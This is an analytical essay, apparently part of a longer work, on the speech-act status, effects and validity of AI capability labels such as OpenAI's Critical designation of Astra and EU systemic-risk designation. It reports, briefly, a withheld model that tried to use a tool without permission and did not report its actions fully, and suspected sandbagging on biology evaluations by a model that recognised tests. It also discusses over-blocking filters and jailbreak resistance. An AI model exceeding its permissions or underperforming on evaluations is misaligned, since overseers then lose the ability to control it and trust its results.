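OpenAI moved from a precaution to a finding on Astra in less than four weeks. It wrote "cannot rule out" on 7 August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold and said it was "designating" the model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dropped "believe" and stated that the model "meets our Critical threshold".

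Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical and was still evaluating it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) nevertheless called OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement a "designation". Axios was wrong about the finding but right that the statement had official force, because OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules.

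The table applies Austin's and Searle's distinctions to these labels. The last column gives examples of what would make each label improper, and doesn't imply that any of them happened.

| Label | What the company asserted | What it decided | False if | Improper if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 | To release the model under ASL-3 | Its evidence did rule this out | It announced protections that it had not put in place |
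| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High | To treat the launch as High | It had such evidence | It used "precaution" to avoid publishing a finding it had made |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | It could not rule out the Critical level | To tighten controls and pause work that fell short of them | Its evidence did rule out that level | It already believed that Astra was Critical |
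| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Astra meets the Critical threshold | To place Astra at that level | Astra can't do what the threshold describes | It timed the finding to suit the release |

Only the September label would be false if Astra turned out to lack the capability. The other three concern what the company knew, so later tests of the model can't refute them directly. If OpenAI had privately been sure in early August that Astra was Critical, "cannot rule out" would still have been literally true but badly misleading.

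The September label also depends on which description of Critical a reader uses. A model meets OpenAI's formal threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI described the level more loosely at the start of its September post, where it said that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed human help twice a day would fit this looser description but not the first formal condition.

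As evidence, OpenAI described tests by experts in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also drew on other benchmarks and assessments. The two test results are impressive, but by themselves they don't establish that Astra can do the same to *many* critical systems. Anyone checking the label should compare the evidence with the formal threshold and ask how much the experts helped.

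### "Medium" persuasion

Even a label that states a plain finding can hide much disagreement in the results. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines the "Medium" score for persuasion that OpenAI gave GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI had tested text and voice separately against thresholds it set in advance. Voice scored as low risk, while text "marginally" crossed into medium.

GPT-4o's articles and text chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. In the voice study, which had over 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as human ones. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

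Samadi worries that people will repeat "Medium" more often than "marginally" or "text only". He doesn't accuse OpenAI of hiding these qualifications, since it published them under the score. His evidence is a close reading of the document, not a study of readers, but Fortune's treatment of the ChatGPT agent label a year later suggests he is right to worry.

A one-word rating can still be useful. Someone who wants to spread propaganda can choose text over voice, so it makes sense to base a safety score on the riskier format. An average of the two would understate what that person could do. But "Medium" would mislead someone deciding whether to allow a voice assistant, because the voice result matters more for that decision. OpenAI could have served both purposes by publishing "text: Medium, voice: Low" with equal prominence.

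OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether in 2025, on the grounds that such risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Whoever is right, the change took away the category without changing what any model could do. (Ortmann makes a similar point about Pluto, which astronomers can classify without affecting it in any way.)

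### A label that the law creates

The European Union's AI Act gives one label legal force. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

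Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Providers can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

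The AI Act's presumption resembles a precautionary label. Training a model with a lot of computing power doesn't prove that it is capable, since a developer can waste that power, but the law treats the model as capable until the provider shows otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to be cautious about their own models, whereas the Act puts the burden of proof on the provider whether it agrees or not.

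Designation under the EU AI Act is closer to an umpire's call than to a statement of fact. The European Commission has to apply criteria listed in an annex to the Act, so it can get the facts wrong. But the model keeps its status until the Commission withdraws the designation or a court annuls it, and the provider has to comply in the meantime, even if it is sure the Commission has made a mistake.

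The EU's category is not quite a dangerous-capability label, however. The criteria include how many business users a model has, so its reach can count as well as its abilities. And because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones available, Heron could fall outside the category simply because better models had appeared, while still being able to help an amateur make a weapon.

### Is a label just an assertion with a policy attached?

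A sceptic might object that a label is only a statement of fact. OpenAI asserted that Astra meets a threshold, and the restrictions followed from a policy it already had for models that do. Similarly, a nurse who records a temperature of 39°C has only taken a measurement, even if the hospital isolates feverish patients.

We can test this by changing the speaker. Ortmann compares an economist who calls a bank unstable with an official who has the power to declare it insolvent. The economist may cause a panic if depositors believe her, but only the official can change the bank's legal status. Similarly, if the SecureBio biologists who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI had announced that it met the definition of High, their claim would have been as true or false as the same claim from OpenAI. But their announcement alone would not have activated OpenAI's safeguards.

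The sceptic can fairly reply that the hospital acts on its own nurses' readings and ignores those of passers-by. A policy can respond to only some people's assertions, and they are still just assertions. So changing the speaker doesn't settle whether a label is a statement or an act. A more useful question is what the duty to restrict a model depends on, and the rules differ on this.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI required safeguards for any model that "reaches" a threshold. For the Critical level, it also said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Under this wording, the duty begins when the model reaches the threshold. Suppose a model reached Critical on 1 July but OpenAI found out only on 1 September. OpenAI would have owed the safeguards for two months without knowing it. The September label would only have reported an existing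 duty, so the sceptic is right about labels of this kind.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the duty to apply stricter protections depended partly on the state of the company's own investigation, because a model it had not yet cleared needed them even if the model was harmless. An EU designation goes further. If a model doesn't already qualify under the Act's other route, its provider has no duty until the Commission designates the model, so the designation can't simply report an existing duty.

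If the duty to restrict a model depends on what the model can do, outsiders can accuse a developer of failing to restrict a dangerous model that it never labelled. If the duty depends on an official decision, the developer can answer that it made no such decision and so broke no rule. A developer that wants to be accountable to outsiders should use the first kind of rule, even though it may then break its own policy by honest mistake.

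Precautionary labels are harder for the sceptic to explain. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without claiming that it had High capability, so there was no assertion of capability to trigger a policy. The sceptic could call this a decision accompanied by an expression of doubt. That seems accurate, but it means giving up the view that every label is an assertion.

Philosophers of science have also questioned whether asserting something is ever just stating a fact. In *Assertion, Nonepistemic Values, and Scientific Practice* (2017), Paul Franco shifts the debate about inductive risk from what scientists privately accept to what they assert. He argues that because asserting something is a social act, non-scientific values have a legitimate role in deciding whether to do it. Jeffrey's skater can try the ice without first accepting that it is safe, but if she tells a friend that it is safe,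 the friend can blame her for saying so.

In *Speech Act Theory and the Multiple Aims of Science* (2019), Franco adds that acts such as describing and explaining have different conditions of success. Neither paper is about AI labels, but the point applies to them easily. A warning about an improbable danger can be good if the danger is serious enough, whereas a finding requires more than a serious possibility. If OpenAI was warning people about ChatGPT agent, as Semafor reported, mixed evidence was probably enough, but it would not have justified the finding that Fortune described.

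This approach risks leading speakers to choose their assertions for the results. Stephen John calls this "wishful speaking" in *Science, Truth and Dictatorship* (2019), to distinguish it from wishful thinking. A developer's staff could hold accurate beliefs about a model and still publish whichever label they want the public to believe. Calling the label an act doesn't excuse this, because the staff are still making a claim about the model, just as an umpire who calls a safe runner out to please the crowd is still making a false claim about the play.

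### A company's authority over its own product

A company needs nobody's permission to restrict its own model, so its power to apply a precautionary label raises few problems. Its authority is more doubtful when it declines to apply a label, because that decision exposes other people to whatever danger the model poses, and owning a model doesn't give a company the right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

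The company also makes promises. When OpenAI revised its framework, it said its two levels map to "specific operational commitments". But OpenAI wrote those commitments, decides when they apply and can change them. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, points out that OpenAI's leaders can also accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, although a board committee oversees them. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The rewriting began before OpenAI had decided whether Astra was Critical.

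There can be good reasons to revise safety rules after a serious incident, and the new rules may well be stricter. But a company that changes its rules while it is judging a model under them should expect objections. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by judging each model under the rules in force when its tests began, unless the new ones are stricter.

The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* doubts that the framework is much of a commitment. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes gave a general reason for such doubts by arguing that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Developers are not quite in that position. Samadi recounts that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments asked them to define thresholds for intolerable risks and specify what they would do if a model approached or crossed one. Those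 who signed made a voluntary promise to somebody else.

California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by making some false statements unlawful. Developers of frontier models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, and large developers may not make them about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can still set its own threshold, but lying about whether a model meets it could break the law.

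People also don't have to believe a label just because its issuer had the power to apply it. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they usually have a financial interest in clearing them, so a label should often be more convincing than a clearance. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is dangerous, and that its developer labels half of its dangerous models and 5% of its harmless ones. If the developer labels the model, her estimate should rise to about 94%. If the developer clears it, her estimate should fall only to about 44%. In this case, independent testers would do more good by checking the models the developer has cleared than the ones it has labeled.

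## What effects do labels have, and can a label change what it describes?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level, its most serious label so far. The label didn't keep Astra off the market, but it did affect who could use which functions. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it built stronger protections. Some of that delay was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra, and might have happened without any label.

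A label's effect is the difference between what happened after the developer issued it and what would have happened with the same test results but no label. We can observe only what happened, and most of the record comes from the developers themselves.

### Restrictions and who bore the cost

| Label | What followed | Who bore the cost | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, May 2025 | Stricter protections, mainly against weapons misuse | Anthropic | Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model this way |
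| ChatGPT agent as High in biology, July 2025 | Stronger biology safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI had outlined plans for stronger safeguards in June |
| Astra as possibly Critical, 7 August 2026 | A pause in Astra work below the new security standard; monitoring of all its tool use | OpenAI's research teams | The Hugging Face incident and a two-week training pause |
| Astra as Critical, 1 September 2026 | Advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers; extra checks for everyone else | Defenders without access; users with interrupted tasks | OpenAI was applying lessons from Hugging Face |
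| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as Critical, November 2026 | Tighter limits on security work | Vulnerability researchers | Higher exploit scores; weaker resistance to attempts to get around the model's rules |

Labels can also lead to funding. In February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, it offered $10 million in credits to security teams with a record of fixing flaws, according to Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news.

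In September OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for trusted security workers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it. This could affect people who weren't doing security work, including anyone who left an agent running for a long time. If the monitor for misaligned behaviour paused a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI might ask the user to review the action, but a task run through the API, which connects the model to other software, would stop.

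The models OpenAI released in November were more capable but less useful to some customers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that the new models were less helpful than GPT-6 Astra on permitted security tasks, because it had tightened the default restrictions.

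OpenAI also measures how often a model completes advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High, completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards that apply to the public and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which is for defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for this work and offered through a separate tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. These figures don't show how many of the failed requests were legitimate, and some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's higher rate may come from its special training rather than from looser rules.

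Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5 much more bluntly in biology. At launch, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. It expected to block many harmless questions, but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complained that the safeguards would stop people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

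Anthropic loosened the filter that August, but according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional researchers couldn't yet rely on Fable 5. 0dev's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biosecurity Guardrails, Reducing False Positives by 85%*, a second-hand summary, doesn't give the starting rate. An 85% cut would leave the filter blocking about 14% of harmless biology questions if it originally blocked 95% of them, or 3% if it originally blocked 20%.

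Anthropic imposed the block because Fable 5's abilities could serve both medicine and weapons. That is a judgment about capability, but a company could impose the same block without putting the model in any official category.

We should be even more careful about blaming a label whenever a biologist is blocked from using a model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had closed the accounts of several researchers, one of whom wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company couldn't tell whether their intentions were benign. It closed the accounts because the researchers had combined sensitive research with attempts to hide their location and purpose, and it could have done so whatever label the model had.

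Restrictions can also make people less safe if they keep defenders from finding flaws. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued for broad access because its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, an advantage defenders could use while it lasted. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and that developers published fixes for all four. In a wider review using several companies' models, software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in broad access, and these examples come from defenders to whom it gave access. No one has figures for the flaws that other defenders would have found.

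### Separating the label from everything else

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. Attributing all of that cost to the label would overstate its effect.

The two-week pause in training was mostly a response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later said it paused after the break-in to strengthen its training systems, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation. Fortune also reported that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, which was a good reason to improve monitoring regardless of Astra's capabilities.

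A narrower measure is much more likely to be an effect of the label. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After determining on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If Astra's tool use takes 100 units of computing power, and 70 of them go to training and evaluations that were already monitored, then monitoring everything takes 20 more units. The label accounts for only 6 of those, which is 20% of the other 30.

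Even those 6 units may be due more to the test results than to the label. A company whose agents had just attacked another company would probably have tightened its controls on a stronger model even without a framework or a category called Critical.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can take a stricter step for reasons other than a capability label. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model had tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. (OpenAI may still use the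 underlying model as a starting point for later ones, so it didn't necessarily lose all the work.)

These faults concern what the model tends to do, not what it can do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical label and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved badly. But a judgment about capability may also have contributed to the decision to withhold it, because OpenAI requires a very high standard of alignment from models with Critical cyber capabilities and might have tolerated the same behaviour in a weaker model.

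GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same cyber label, Critical, but GPT-6.2 had tighter restrictions, so the label can't explain the difference. Infobae attributes the tightening to the new models' results in hacking tests. In the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted the refusal boundaries after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its rules) less well. Either explanation could be right.

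Competition may have the opposite effect. In November, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI had put models on open sale with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier, and that Google was selling a leading model for legal and tax work at less than half the usual frontier price. Commercial pressure could have encouraged OpenAI to release GPT-6.2 sooner, although the timing alone doesn't show that it did. PYMNTS concluded that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That is a sensible assumption for a bank's security team, but it overlooks the refusals that limit how much of the model's ability the public can use.

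Publicity can have effects without any label. In June 2026 Fable 5 went offline after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Cremieux's anonymous biologist partly blamed Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons and calling for government powers to block dangerous models. The biologist concedes that Amodei hadn't asked for export controls. Officials might have acted because of the essay, Anthropic's claims about the model, or their own evidence. We would need a record of their reasons to know which, and the essay's timing is only weak evidence that it influenced them.

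### The same label under a different policy

A developer can change a label's effects without changing the label. Suppose Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the company's threshold for known biological weapons, and that adequate safeguards will not be ready for six months.

Anthropic's original policy would have stopped work for those six months. The company dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026. The same finding might still stop work if Anthropic had a clear lead, but it might cause no delay if a rival had caught up. These effects could differ even if the model, the evidence and the wording of the label were the same. Predictions about later labels based on those of 2025 therefore need to account for changes in policy and competition.

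OpenAI made its August statement on Astra under a stricter rule. Axios reported that the company's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. But the company was soon rewriting that framework, so later Critical labels may have different consequences.

### Can a label make itself true or false?

A statement can affect the thing it describes. Ortmann distinguishes three kinds of "performativity", each narrower than the one before. A statement is *generically* performative if it has any effect on the world. It is *reflexively* performative if it changes the thing it refers to in a way that affects whether the statement is true. It is *constitutively* performative if making the statement creates the thing it refers to, as when someone resigns by saying "I resign".

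In Ortmann's example, an economist who calls a bank unstable makes a reflexive statement. If depositors believe her and withdraw their money, the bank becomes less stable. Another economist might know that the bank is weak but call it stable, hoping to prevent a run. If depositors trusted him, his false statement could help make the bank stable.

Medical advice can have large effects, but these usually don't change whether the advice was right. If a doctor tells a patient that exercise would lengthen his life, he may take up running or ignore her, but the connection between exercise and health stays the same.

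Ortmann insists that we can't classify a statement until we know what it refers to, which matters for labels. The label "Without safeguards, Heron can help an amateur make a biological weapon" resembles the doctor's advice. The developer may respond by restricting Heron or locking it away, but the unprotected version that the evaluators tested keeps that ability.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of model variants that shared the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the learned weights) but had different safeguards. An early variant without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The refusals changed what a user could get, but they are no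 reason to think the underlying model had become worse at biology.

A label such as "Heron is likely to cause serious harm this year" can change the risk it describes. If the label leads to good safeguards, it lowers the risk and so makes the prediction less accurate. If it mainly gives attackers an idea, it raises the risk, much as the economist's warning weakens the bank.

The announcement "Heron is now a restricted model" is constitutive, meaning that it makes Heron a restricted model, when the developer's own rules give it that force. An EU designation is also constitutive, but neither one shows what Heron can do.

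A label can affect whether a model continues to meet a threshold that depends on the outside world. For example, whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold depends partly on how well defended real systems are. During its tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, which OpenAI began disclosing to its maintainers. If a label led defenders to fix enough flaws like these, Astra might stop meeting the threshold even though its weights hadn't changed. The label would still have been true when OpenAI issued it. Anthropic's automated-research threshold is more exposed to this feedback because it depends partly on the pace of AI progress, which the restrictions attached to a label could slow.

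Labels might also affect how later models behave in tests. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised its biology evaluations and did worse than it could have. OpenAI found more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, but outside evaluators disagreed about its biological ability, so this is hard to check. If models learned from published reports that high scores lead to restrictions, old labels could distort the evidence for new ones. Nobody has shown that this happens, and it would change the models' test results rather than their abilities.

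### From a 4% risk to a 1% risk

Suppose Heron has the capability. If the developer issues no label, the chance that somebody uses it in a serious attack over the next year is 4%. If the developer issues one, the label brings safeguards that reduce the chance to 1%, a cut of three quarters. A year then passes without an attack, and critics call the label alarmist.

They are drawing far too much from a quiet year. If Heron is dangerous and the safeguards work, the chance of no attack is 99%. If Heron is harmless, it is 100%. An observer who began by thinking there was a 60% chance that Heron was dangerous should now put it at

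(0.6 × 0.99) / (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 1) = 59.8%.

Even if the developer had issued no label, a quiet year would have lowered her estimate only to 59.0%, because attacks are rare anyway.

The developer can't claim much credit for the quiet year either. Suppose the observer is sure that Heron is dangerous but thinks there is an even chance that the label had no effect and left the risk at 4%. After a year without an attack, the probability that the label worked rises only from 50% to 50.8%. An attack would be much stronger evidence, raising the probability that the label had no effect from 50% to 80%. But it wouldn't show that the label was false, and if Heron's help had been essential to the attack, the label would have been accurate.

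Crediting the label with 3 points of benefit also assumes that the developer would have left Heron unprotected without it. The developer might have added the same safeguards anyway because of the test results. If there was a two-in-three chance of that, the risk without the label was (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 4%) = 2%. The label then reduced the risk by one point rather than three, even though the safeguards are just as effective.

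### Evidence that would identify the effect

In principle, researchers could compare how often labelled and unlabelled models are involved in attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yearly rates of 4% and 1% at the 5% significance level, they would need to observe about 420 dangerous models in each group for a year. There aren't that many frontier models, and nobody should leave hundreds of dangerous ones unprotected for an experiment.

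It is more practical to study the steps between the label and the harm. Before testing a model, a developer could write down which safeguards it already plans to use and which it would add after each possible result. If it had already planned a biology filter, the filter shouldn't be counted as an effect of the label. Dated internal records can help in the same way. The extension of Astra's monitoring is unusually good evidence because OpenAI gave the date of the decision and the reason for it.

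Researchers could also compare models that had similar evidence but were placed just above or just below a threshold. If the models just above it received far stronger protection, the label probably made a difference. Researchers would have to check that the committee hadn't placed a model above the threshold because it already wanted to restrict that model. Because the thresholds are defined in words and only a few models fall near each one, this method would give a rough answer at best.

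The burden on legitimate users is easier to measure. A developer could have a proposed filter record which requests it would have blocked, without blocking them. Experts could then review a random sample, including requests the filter would have allowed, and judge which were harmless. If the filter would have blocked 30 of 200 biology questions they judged harmless, the developer could report a false-positive rate of 15%. The developer would have to keep its existing safeguards running during the trial.

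Measuring the benefit also requires knowing what blocked attackers do next. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user who, after a refusal, used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach less restricted models. If half of the attacks that Heron's safeguards prevent go ahead with another model's help, the safeguards still cut the risk from Heron by 3 percentage points, from 4% to 1%, but they cut the total risk by only 1.5 points. A developer that tracked only its own product would therefore overstate the benefit by a factor of two.

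A developer can separate the effect of deciding on a label from the effect of publicizing it only if the two happen at different times. OpenAI published its August statement on Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, so any change that week could have come from either. If a developer strengthened its safeguards at once and announced the label a month later, it could count attempted misuse before and after the announcement. A sharp rise just after the announcement, without a similar rise at other companies, would suggest that the label had attracted attackers.

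## Do theories of testing count consequences as part of validity?

A developer that counted every harmless question its biology filter blocked would know one downside of restricting the model, but not whether it was an objection to the label, to the test behind the label, or only to the filter. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued about a similar problem for decades, because schools and employers use test scores to decide who gets a place or a job. They agree that a good test must be valid, but disagree about whether harm from using a test can make it less valid.

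An example helps show where these theories differ. A vaccine laboratory uses a hypothetical model, Curlew, to plan its experiments. Curlew's developer then labels it as able to help amateurs make biological weapons and cuts off most of its help with virology, which sets the laboratory back six months. We can compare two versions of this example, with the same label and the same delay. In the *recall case*, the developer relied on 200 textbook questions, of which Curlew answered 180 correctly, but Curlew can't coach a beginner through an experiment. In the *access case*, the developer ran a sound laboratory trial and Curlew does have the capability, but the rule attached to the label blocks every question that mentions a virus, whoever asks it.

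The testing theorists weren't writing about AI labels, so their verdicts on Curlew are inferences from their general positions.

### Messick's four boxes

Traditional theory divided validity into three kinds. A test had content validity if it covered the right material, criterion validity if it predicted an outcome of interest, and construct validity if its scores reflected the trait, or "construct", the test was meant to measure. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, thought this view fragmented and incomplete. He defined validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both people's interpretations of scores and the actions they base on them.

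Whether a test is valid therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Curlew's 180 correct answers may support the claim that it knows a lot of biology without supporting the claim that it can help an amateur make a weapon. Messick used "score" broadly enough to include ratings of objects and institutions as well as people, so his theory needs little stretching to cover AI models.

He arranged the work of validation in a table with four boxes, here put as questions.

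| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Do the scores mean what we take them to mean? | Are they also relevant to this purpose, and do the benefits of testing justify its costs? |
| **Consequences** | What value judgments does that meaning carry, including the name we give it? | What happens to people and society when we use the scores this way? |

The box on interpretation and consequences is the least familiar. Messick pointed out that words such as "intelligence" and "competence" carry value judgments that the scores may not support, and that people often act on these judgments. *On Consequential Validity*, a journal editorial, gives the example of a test that reports a "resilience quotient". The name suggests that resilience is a single quantity, although researchers have found that it has several dimensions.

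The label "High capability in biology" could mislead in the same way, since a model may be good at designing DNA but poor at troubleshooting a failed cell culture. In the recall case, the developer could have reported "textbook biology: 90%", which would have described the test result just as accurately without suggesting anything about weapons.

Messick described two main ways a measurement goes wrong. It can leave out something relevant, which he called construct underrepresentation, or let something irrelevant affect the scores, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. A science test written in difficult English makes some pupils' scores too low, while a reading test that uses a famous passage makes some too high. The recall test has both faults, because it omits practical coaching and raises the scores of models that have memorised textbooks.

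What counts as irrelevant depends on what the testers want to measure. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is relevant to a test of broader "mathematical power". Similarly, Curlew's refusals are irrelevant to a test of what it can do but relevant to a test of what the public can get from it.

Messick holds that bad consequences do not by themselves make the use of a test invalid, but that "adverse social consequences should not be attributable to any source of test invalidity". A harm counts against validity if it occurs because the test left out something relevant or measured something irrelevant. If the harm follows from an accurate description, Messick treats it as a problem of social policy.

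The six lost months therefore count against validity in the recall case, because a better test would have prevented them, but not in the access case. The condition also covers missed capabilities. Suppose a model that remembered textbooks poorly but was excellent at coaching beginners had been cleared on the same 200 questions, and an attack followed. That harm would be attributable to the test's failure to measure coaching.

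The access case still exposes a tension in Messick's theory. His definition of validity includes the appropriateness of actions, and blocking a reputable vaccine laboratory looks inappropriate. His requirement that scores be relevant to their use probably offers the best way to resolve this tension. The trial showed what Curlew can do, but it provided no evidence about who was asking or why, so it couldn't by itself justify treating a vaccine laboratory like an anonymous stranger. On this reading, the developer's use of the score lacks support because relevant evidence is missing, not because the use does harm. Messick admitted that his boxes overlap and that the distinctions between them "may seem fuzzy".

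Messick had earlier separated the scientific and ethical questions about tests more sharply. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he wrote that we can decide on scientific grounds whether a test measures what we think it does, but need ethical grounds to decide whether a proposed use is appropriate. Most of his opponents accept that distinction but object to using the word "validity" for both questions.

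### Keeping consequences out of the definition

In 1997, W. James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, argued that consequences are not part of validity, which he thought should concern only the accuracy of what we infer from scores. He agreed that people who make and use tests should pay attention to consequences, but he thought that including them in validity would confuse people and distract them from accuracy. Popham would presumably reject the inference from Curlew's textbook answers to the label, even if no laboratory had lost a day's work. He would find nothing invalid in the access case, though he could still object strongly to the blocking rule.

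In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Hathcoat (2013) explains in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* that this makes validity a yes-or-no property of the test itself, whereas Messick treated it as a matter of degree and a property of interpretations.

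The word "cause" matters here because a test can predict an ability that doesn't produce its scores. Hathcoat recalls that many early testers considered a test valid for anything it could predict. Suppose that in 20 older models, textbook recall and the ability to coach beginners had always improved together, because larger models were better at both. The recall test would then have predicted coaching ability very well. But if Curlew's developer had trained it heavily on biology textbooks, its score would have risen while its coaching stayed poor. If the developer had relied on the old correlation, it would have overestimated Curlew's coaching ability, because that ability had never produced the recall scores.

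If the attribute has to exist, a developer also has to say what it is measuring. "Can help an amateur" describes a relation between Curlew and a person, and a model that helps a chemistry graduate may be no use to someone with no lab experience. The developer would have to specify which kind of amateur it means or identify a property of Curlew that produces the help. Anthropic's automated-research threshold fits the definition even less well, because it depends partly on the pace of progress across the industry.

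In an earlier paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh classed "when and how should we use test scores?" as an ethical question, separate from what validity means. On their view, the recall test is invalid as a measure of help with weapons, though it may be a valid measure of recall. The laboratory trial in the access case is valid if Curlew's capability produced the results, regardless of the blocking rule.

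This definition is clear but leaves out a lot. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes its proposers admitting that a valid test, in their sense, needn't be reliable, predict well or be free from bias. She also argues that the definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores. If practice on similar questions affects intelligence test scores as well as intelligence does, most people would want that to count against the test's validity. Leaked questions cause the same problem when testing AI models, and a developer who called such a test valid because skill caused some of the variation would mislead readers.

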